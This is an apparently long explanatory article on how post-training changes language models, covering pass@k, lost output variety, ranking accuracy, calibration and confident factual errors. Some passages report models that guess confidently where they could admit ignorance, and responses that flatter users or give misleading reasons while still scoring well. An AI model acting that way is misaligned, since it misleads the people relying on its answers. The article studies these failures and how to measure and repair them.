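The formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the share of correct answers, gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. With one correct answer in ten and k equal to 5, it gives 41 percent. The unbiased estimate is 50 percent, because five answers drawn at random from the ten have an even chance of including the correct one.

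A model's score can depend heavily on k, the number of samples it gets per problem. OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with 100. The best temperature also depends on k, and for one smaller model it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100. A comparison at one fixed temperature may therefore favour one model at small k and another at large k.

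Pass@k is a poor measure for multiple-choice tests because guessing works too well. Picking among four options at random gives a pass@10 of 94 percent, which is higher than the calibrated model's in the example. Pass@k suits programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. In mathematics a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so researchers have to check some solutions by hand.

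The best-known evidence that pass@k can reveal a loss of variety comes from RLVR rather than preference tuning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with RLVR and no SFT, on several mathematics tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

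Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. If training had simply sharpened the token probabilities, as in the worked example, the change would have been easier to reverse this way.

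Later studies dispute what the crossover means. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a 7-billion-parameter model that beat its starting point by about 10 percent at every k from 1 to 1,024 on recent programming problems. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the model started from an SFT model trained on a stronger model's outputs and used a different training recipe, but it does show that a fall at large k is not inevitable.

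Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the model may have learned something new despite the fall in pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. More training on the problem can't improve that figure, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model finds most often. In their experiments, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

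Their main training run is the closest real match to the worked example. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two mathematics tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no effect from the 15 extra passes.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common. Likewise, all the losses in the worked example occur on the 40 percent of questions where the most common answer was wrong. The evidence that preference tuning follows this pattern is weaker. When Slocum and colleagues compared DPO with a more varied alternative, the extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and only at some settings.

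### What else the score discards

Pass@k still depends on an answer key, so variety raises the score only when it produces a correct answer that the model would otherwise miss. A model that finds ten different proofs gets the same score as one that repeats a single proof ten times. Pass@k can't measure variety in stories and plans, which have no answer key.

Even when an answer can be checked, the answer key may not cover every correct answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that comparing programs with a reference solution often gave wrong programs higher scores than right ones, because a correct program can look very different from the reference. They ran the programs against tests instead, which solves the problem for code, but there is no equivalent test for a question about how to reduce income inequality.

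On questions of opinion, an average can hide whose views the model represents. Suppose the probabilities in the worked example were the shares of the public who hold each of four opinions, and the answer key listed the most common one as correct. The original model and the sharpened one would both score 100 percent, but the original would give one of the other three opinions 40 percent of the time, and the sharpened one less than half a percent of the time. Averaging over users can also hide who is represented. A model whose answers suit people 60 percent of the time might suit everyone equally often, or it might always suit the same 60 percent of people and never the rest.

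Most accuracy benchmarks give zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so they don't distinguish a confident error from an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right scores a quarter of a mark on average. Tuning that replaced every "I don't know" with a guess would therefore raise the score, even if most of the guesses were wrong. Scoring rules that deduct marks for confident errors can remove the incentive to guess.

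Finally, a program marks the responses by checking only the final letter or number. The rest of the response could flatter the user, give a misleading reason for a correct answer, or change the user's mind about something else without affecting the score. Benchmark questions also rarely mention what the user believes, so they rarely test whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user.

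### Good ranking scores and unusable text

Developers who tune on preferences often track a different kind of accuracy, the share of unseen response pairs in which the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) show that this figure can stay high while the model loses the ability to write. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses about driving, ranked from best to worst. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the best response first 99.5 percent of the time. But 96 percent of the responses it wrote itself broke down, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

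An argument like the order-preservation one applies to the training loss, which depends only on differences between the scores of responses. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged. During training, the model's internal states shifted in nearly the same direction for preferred and rejected responses. In four runs that collapsed, this shared shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. (A fall of 15 nats divides a token's probability by about 3 million.) Most of the lost probability went to tokens that appeared in none of the compared responses. When Li and colleagues added the shift to an untrained copy of the model, it collapsed in the same way. When they added random shifts of the same size, it did not.

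The team then compared 17 versions of Llama-2 tuned on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They used two public reward models to assess whether each version's responses to 300 new prompts were better than the base model's. The versions that ranked unseen responses most accurately tended to beat the base model least often, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. A correlation of −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed. The reward models were also trained on preferences, so they are not a substitute for human readers.

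Most of the collapses occurred in base models that had not been through SFT and were tuned with a loss that averages over tokens and keeps pushing responses apart long after the model ranks them correctly. With standard DPO, at most 3 percent of responses broke down, and the tuned models beat the base model on about two-thirds of prompts. The result therefore does not mean that preference tuning usually destroys a model. The DPO versions also had some of the lowest ranking accuracies, about 63 percent, so much of the negative correlation reflects differences between training losses.

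Li and colleagues took a public SFT model and tuned it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, using the settings its developers recommend. Tripling the amount of training raised ranking accuracy from 67 to 75 percent. But the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the tuned model's response higher than the SFT model's fell from 63 to 34 percent. None of the responses after the longer training were repetitive or nearly empty, so a simple check for broken text would not have detected the decline either.

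## Confidence that no longer matches correctness

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent. Base models often come close to this. The assistants built from them are usually overconfident, sometimes by 50 percentage points or more, even when their benchmark scores have hardly changed. Studies that follow a model from one training stage to the next show that preference tuning adds to the overconfidence, but in some recipes SFT and RLVR do too.

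### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

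ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a model's answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 90 percent, and 75 percent of them are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 60 percent, and 60 percent of them are right. The model's ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

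A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out that a model assigning a 25 percent chance to every option on a four-choice test has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25 percent. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no help in spotting errors, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A model can have a good AUROC and a bad ECE if its confidence is too high everywhere but still higher for correct answers.

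Expected calibration error (ECE) values from different studies are hard to compare because some are calculated from only the model's top answer and others from every answer option. The bins used to group confidence scores also differ.

### Three kinds of confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of estimating a model's confidence into three groups. One group uses token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the estimate is the probability of the chosen letter, usually as a share of the total for all the letters. For a written answer, researchers multiply or average the probabilities of its tokens, but the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

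Measuring confidence by agreement among samples avoids this problem. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. This takes many times as much computation as a single answer.

Finally, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly high". This statement is generated text, so it need not agree with the model's probabilities, and preference tuning can also affect it separately. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Training against a reward model with this bias teaches a language model to express more confidence.

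### Base models compared with released assistants

The effect first attracted attention with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated, but it no longer was after post-training with RLHF. Xiao and colleagues describe the same problem across several models and tuning methods.

Hu and colleagues give the clearest figures for models whose accuracy barely changed. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 42.4 percent in the base model to 39.8 percent in the released assistant, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.53. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy went from 43.6 to 43.1 percent and ECE from 0.06 to 0.45. Across all seven pairs of models, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 before post-training and between 0.33 and 0.66 after it. If the Gemma assistant was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 93 percent, 53 points above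 its accuracy. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent.

The chat format could cause some of this miscalibration, since evaluators normally wrap a question to an assistant in markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the format from that of tuning by testing six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. The base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06. With the same plain prompt, the tuned models averaged 0.19, and the chat format raised this to 0.22. Most of the increase therefore came from the changes that tuning made to the weights. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format.

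All these comparisons cover post-training as a whole, not preference tuning alone.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this is a by-product of the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model puts 70 percent of its probability on one answer to each question in a group, and that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the 70 percent to 60 and sharing the difference among the other answers would reduce the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. A miscalibrated model can therefore always lower its loss through a simple adjustment to its probabilities.

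Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it can't lower its loss by raising or lowering the probability of its most likely answer according to how confident it is. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture, because it assumes that pretraining finds any improvement of this kind that is easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the model has to choose its first word differently, so it must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. For example, it must predict how likely it is to say Paris, but not whether Paris is correct.

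Training on a reward instead favors always choosing the answer that is more likely to be correct. Suppose that on a certain type of question, answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent, and the model chooses A with probability q. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. The next-token loss is lowest when q is 0.6. A KL penalty keeps q below 1, but only slightly with the usual settings. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule it out. SFT uses the next-token loss, so it should preserve calibration on questions like those in its training data.

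Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

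Writing out their reasoning made even base models poorly calibrated, as the theory predicts, because a model can't determine its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. On school arithmetic, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so they were underconfident rather than overconfident.

The same paper isolates the effect of preference tuning by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with both SFT and DPO. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly worse. This matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence comes from a single model family.

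### Confident errors on factual questions

Losing some calibration may be desirable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a base model that matches its training text well must invent some facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern to learn them from. They conclude that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", since they should not make things up. Users are better off when an assistant says "I don't know" where the base model would have guessed a date, even though this departs from the training distribution.

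In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more confident errors in post-trained models than in their base versions. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and places. They measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table compares the base and tuned versions, and its last column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

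| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of answers at that confidence that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.10 → 0.38 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.04 → 0.40 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.02 → 0.26 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.02 → 0.26 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
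| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.07 → 0.37 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. They also gave more correct answers with high confidence, so the last column is the fairer measure. If the confidence were accurate, at most 5 percent of high-confidence answers would be wrong. The base models stayed within that limit, but the tuned models far exceeded it. One tuned model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99 percent confidence. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes rather than marking errors.

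Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in this comparison, so accuracy scores would have detected a problem. But another table in the paper shows accuracy rising after tuning. For Mistral-7B, it rises from 28.5 to 38.2 percent on one of the two question sets and from 45.1 to 59.6 percent on the other. In that table, confident errors increase 10-fold for Qwen3-8B and 26-fold for Mistral-7B, compared with 35-fold and 14-fold in the first comparison. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy, though different prompts may explain it. Confident errors increase greatly in both tables, but the size of the increase for any one model is uncertain.

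Huang and colleagues found that the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when tested without the chat format. The base Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors, and the tuned model made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it, so removing the format eliminated about half of the increase. It eliminated two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85 percent for Llama 3 8B. These counts don't support their conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase. The prompts also weren't quite equivalent, because those for the base models included two worked examples and those for the tuned models without the chat format included none. The chat format appears to matter more for written answers than it did for the letters A to D on MMLU.

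Evaluators often catch invented answers by asking again and seeing whether the answer changes. To measure this variation with semantic entropy, they sample several answers, group them by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the answers agree and rises the more they differ. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones, barely better than chance. When they drew ten new samples for each confident error, 68 percent of the errors were stable, with the same false name recurring.

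A tuned model's confidence can still help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The resampling doesn't rule this out, because it concentrated on answers to which the model had already given at least 95 percent probability, where samples mostly agree even when the answer is wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured confidence over all answers, using token probabilities for some tasks and, for others, asking the model whether its answer was correct. Across seven tests, five post-trained models had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81. Their confidence was much too high, but it was usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

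### How much each training stage adds

To find where the confident errors come from, Huang and colleagues ran the same questions through the four public checkpoints of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length can't explain the results. Entropy at the first token measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible first tokens.

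| Checkpoint | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of answers at that confidence that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

DPO added the largest number of confident errors, 363 of the 789 added in total. But SFT had already doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong, and it reduced entropy more than DPO did. This seems to conflict with the theory that SFT preserves calibration. One possible explanation is that other models generated most of Tülu 3's SFT examples. When a model learns to imitate another model's answers, its confidence can come to reflect how likely the other model is to give an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be correct.

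In a second family, built on Mistral-7B, the count went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is misleading because the SFT model answered in full sentences, and ordinary words like "the" and "official" have many alternatives, which lowers the average probability. With the threshold at 80 percent instead of 95, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. The DPO model wrote even longer answers, which should have lowered its average further, yet it made far more errors above 95 percent than either of the other two.

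RLVR, which uses no preference data, also makes models overconfident. Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, and tested the result on competition mathematics. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Because accuracy improves during RLVR, ordinary ECE can fall even if the model becomes no more cautious, so they counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also trained a version that stated its confidence after each solution and received a separate reward for getting that confidence right. It matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B.

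Many recent assistants, including the Qwen3 models in these studies, were trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. That stage probably causes some of their overconfidence relative to base models.

Preference tuning doesn't always increase expected calibration error (ECE). Xie and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, RLVR or DPO, using the same data from seven benchmark tasks each time.

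| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before additional training | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| RLVR | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that RLVR and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence while confidence stayed the same. Under DPO, the 3.1-point gain in accuracy can explain only about two-thirds of the fall, so confidence probably dropped slightly too. DPO did make confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model was already overconfident, so its calibration had room to improve. The training also used benchmark tasks with known answers, which is very different from training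 on people's preferences.

### Ten passes of DPO, with and without a limit

To test whether DPO's ever-growing margin produces confident errors, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes. They compared standard DPO with a version whose loss stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower for prompts on which the reference model's predictions were uncertain.

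The starting model made 1,615 confident errors. Standard DPO raised the count to only 1,630 after one pass, but to 2,409 after eight passes and 2,137 after ten. Accuracy on the factual questions fell from 47.6 percent after the first pass to 42.9 percent after the tenth. With the ceiling, the model made 1,480 confident errors after ten passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6 percent, but its calibration still worsened. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.279 to 0.363, compared with 0.410 for standard DPO.

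These runs support the account of the DPO loss, but ten passes is much more than developers normally use, and a single pass had a tiny effect. As expected, the model made fewer confident errors with a stronger KL penalty. After one pass, it made 1,701 with β at 0.05 and 1,595 with β at 0.2.

The damage from ten passes of standard DPO barely showed on common benchmarks. The model scored 61.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 62.7 percent for the paper's baseline, and matched the baseline exactly on tests of arithmetic and school science.

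### Ways to restore calibration

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. The developer takes questions with known answers, finds the temperature at which the model's confidence best matches its accuracy, and applies that temperature to all later probabilities, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Xiao and colleagues used it as their main baseline because previous studies had consistently found it the most effective method. If it works, overconfidence on multiple-choice tests is a minor problem for anyone who can see the probabilities and has suitable questions for setting the temperature.

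Raising a model's sampling temperature is less helpful with written answers, because it makes the answers less consistent but doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same error came back 68 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 44 percent at 1. The correct answer appeared 7 percent of the time at 0.7 and 12 percent at 1.

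Users of a commercial assistant often can't see token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in tuned models, but their own results showed the opposite. On MMLU, the six tuned models had an average ECE of 0.22 from the answer letters' probabilities, 0.61 from stated percentages and 0.50 from phrases such as "somewhat high". Part of the difference is due to the method, which had each model rate all four options as though each were the answer. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that gives high confidence to every option scores very badly. The base models also did poorly with percentages, at 0.39.

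The same study found that models overrate answers presented as their own. The researchers showed each model an identical answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and ratings in words were 27 points higher on the same scale. The effect was large in most of the models but only 2 or 3 points in Llama 3.1 70B. Moving the answer to the user's turn is therefore an easy way to get a less inflated estimate without access to the model's internals. The experiment used only tuned models, so it can't show whether preference tuning causes the bias.

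Developers who have the weights of both the base model and the assistant can merge them without further training. Hu and colleagues blended each pair in varying proportions and found mixtures that were better calibrated than the assistant and at least as accurate. On GPQA, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 31.5 percent and the assistant 29.1 percent. A blend with 70 percent of the weight on the assistant scored 33.0 percent, and its expected calibration error was 0.065, compared with the assistant's 0.320. Larger models gained more. The best blends of Gemma-3-12B and 27B beat their assistants on MMLU-Pro by over 4 points. Merging also restored some of the variety that the Gemma-3-12B assistant had lost in open-ended writing.

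Hu and colleagues chose the best blend for each test by trying many proportions on that same test, which makes the results look better than they are, though they report that an even split generally worked well. Merging also undid some of the intended effects of tuning. As the base model's share grew, the blends followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text, and Hu and colleagues warn developers to repeat their safety tests on any merged model.

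Xiao and colleagues start from the finished model instead, since the base and SFT versions are often unavailable. They attribute its overconfidence to preference collapse. The model has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses, and it does the same with the answer letters A to D, whether or not its choice is correct. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model further on multiple-choice questions from the relevant field, with the correct letter as the target. This greatly reduces its confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises its confidence in right ones. ECE fell from 14–20 percent to 2–7 percent without a loss of performance.

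If developers push this training further to gain accuracy, calibration gets worse again. For that case the method adds a second loss term, which groups questions by the model's confidence and penalises differences between that confidence and the accuracy in each group. Xiao and colleagues define a limit as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach, so by definition a model above it can't be perfectly calibrated. Their more useful finding is that preference-tuned models usually fall below this limit, so they can regain calibration without losing accuracy. The method needs labelled questions from each field, and its results are for single-letter answers.

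The extra SFT that lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE to 0.034 is a similar repair. Xie and colleagues tested its effect on a system they built that answers trivia questions from memory and looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original assistant, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25 to 31 percent of questions, because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased lookups from 2 to 84 percent. With the threshold at 0.7, the system looked up documents for 58 percent of questions and got 95 percent of the accuracy gain available from doing so for every question.

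## Where in training the variety of outputs is lost

Post-trained models usually give less varied responses to the same prompt than their base models do. In the open Olmo 3 models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed more of this variety than preference tuning did. The share each stage removed differed greatly between tasks. The training data seem to matter at least as much as the training method.

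### Four measures of variety

To measure output diversity, researchers sample several responses to one prompt, often 16, and compare them. One method is to count the distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) across all the responses. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so researchers divide the count by the number they would expect in random text of the same length. The result, called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), measures variety of wording.

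Embedding distance measures how much responses differ in meaning. A separate model turns each response into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 1 if the responses have little in common. Researchers dispute how well such scores match the differences a reader would notice.

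A third measure is based on whether responses contradict each other. A classifier estimates the probability that one response implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is 1 minus the average difference between them, with the probability of contradiction subtracted from the probability of implication. Responses that all imply each other score near 0, unrelated responses score about 1, and responses that contradict each other score above 1. A high score isn't always desirable, because contradictory summaries of an article can't all be right.

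The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different responses. Put the similarity between every pair of responses into a square table, divide each entry by the number of responses, and find the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. They add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Suppose a model writes four stories, three of them identical and the fourth unrelated to them. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, their entropy is 0.562, and the Vendi score is 1.75. Four identical stories would score 1, two unrelated pairs of identical stories would score 2, and four unrelated stories would score 4. With 16 responses, 15 identical ones and one unrelated one would score about 1.3. Researchers often calculate the similarities from the same embeddings as the embedding distance, in which case the two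 measures aren't independent evidence.

### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues made the best-known early comparison of RLHF with SFT, using models trained to summarise text and to follow instructions. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025), the RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than the SFT models but produced less varied outputs. This comparison can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

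In 2026, researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summarisation and fiction. One checkpoint is the base model, and six come from two lines of assistants. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct line is a conventional assistant. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The other six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

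The table shows the percentage of the base model's embedding distance that each stage removed. The last column shows the percentage that the RL-Zero models kept.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 70 | 8 | 20 | 53 | 71 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 60 | 8 | 9 | 63 | 103 |
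| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 73 | 7 | 73 | 4 | 105 |
| Fiction (WritingPrompts) | 56 | 6 | 49 | 9 | 100 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 62 | 4 | 38 | 23 | 93 |

The final reinforcement learning stage restored 4 percent of the variety in the Think line and removed another 5 percent in the Instruct line. The finished Think model kept 38 percent of the base model's variety, and the finished Instruct model kept 34 percent.

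These percentages understate the effect of DPO because it comes after SFT, when there is less variety left to remove. DPO removed about 37 percent of the remaining variety in the Instruct line and about 11 percent in the Think line. On school arithmetic, however, the Instruct model's variety, measured by embedding distance, rose from 0.105 to 0.141 during DPO, then fell to 0.078 in the last stage.

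The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower temperature reduced the base model's embedding distance by about 11 percent, so the difference in the table is slightly smaller than a user would see at the recommended setting.

The loss of variety came with large gains in quality. A language model acting as judge preferred the Instruct model's stories to the base model's 97 percent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because training changed them less. The same judge rated their stories about level with the base model's, and they solved only 50 to 61 percent of school arithmetic problems on one attempt, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. Still, their training objective had no KL penalty or other term to preserve variety. The type of reward also mattered. Models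 rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent.

### Is the data or the method responsible?

The Think and Instruct lines start from the same base model and go through the same stages in the same order, yet they lose variety at different points. The researchers therefore attribute the difference mostly to the training data. Think's SFT examples come from only two related teacher models, while Instruct's come from many sources. SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so examples with little variety should produce a model with little variety. The variety that remains after SFT then limits the effect of DPO. If a model's responses are already similar, the chosen and rejected responses are too, and DPO has little difference to learn from.

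This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. The two lines differ in the number of teachers, the subjects of the examples, the use of written-out reasoning and the preference pairs. The researchers analysed existing checkpoints and left experiments that change only the data to future work. They recommend drawing SFT examples from several differently trained models, but they haven't tested whether this works.

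Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that SFT data can make a model's outputs less varied in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked models for stories, had a language model label each story by eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and gave higher scores when the labels varied more widely. SFT alone reduced the score, and adding more SFT examples or fitting them more closely reduced it further. Larger models can fit a narrow set of examples more closely, which may explain why, in the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones but larger assistants wrote less varied ones.

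Springer and colleagues also pretrained models with a short description of the topic and other content before each document. During SFT, the model learned to write a response that matched a description, but not which descriptions to choose. In their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85 percent of the gap in story variety between the base model and ordinary SFT. The training method was still SFT, so the loss of variety must have come largely from the choice of content in the examples.

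Preference data from a single teacher model can also reduce variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. To adapt the models to news, they had a larger model write summaries and labelled these as preferred to the original human ones. With DPO and similar methods, embedding distance, a measure of variety, was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.46 for SFT on the Reddit data.

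The summaries picked up the teacher's phrasing. Articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all produced summaries that began "The article discusses". The full template appeared in about 10 percent of the adapted models' summaries, close to the teacher's own rate, but in only 0.2 percent of human ones. A judge model still preferred the adapted DPO model's news summaries to the human references 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for DPO on Reddit data alone. PPO and a related reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, kept more variety with the same teacher, at 0.22 and 0.25, so the method seems to matter as well as the data. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these algorithms keep more variety because they learn from the model's own responses instead of a fixed set.

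### Wording can diverge while meaning converges

On the fiction prompts, Olmo 3's wording became much more varied during post-training, while the stories became more alike in meaning.

| Measure (fiction prompts) | Base | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, after DPO | Instruct, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
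| Contradiction score | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

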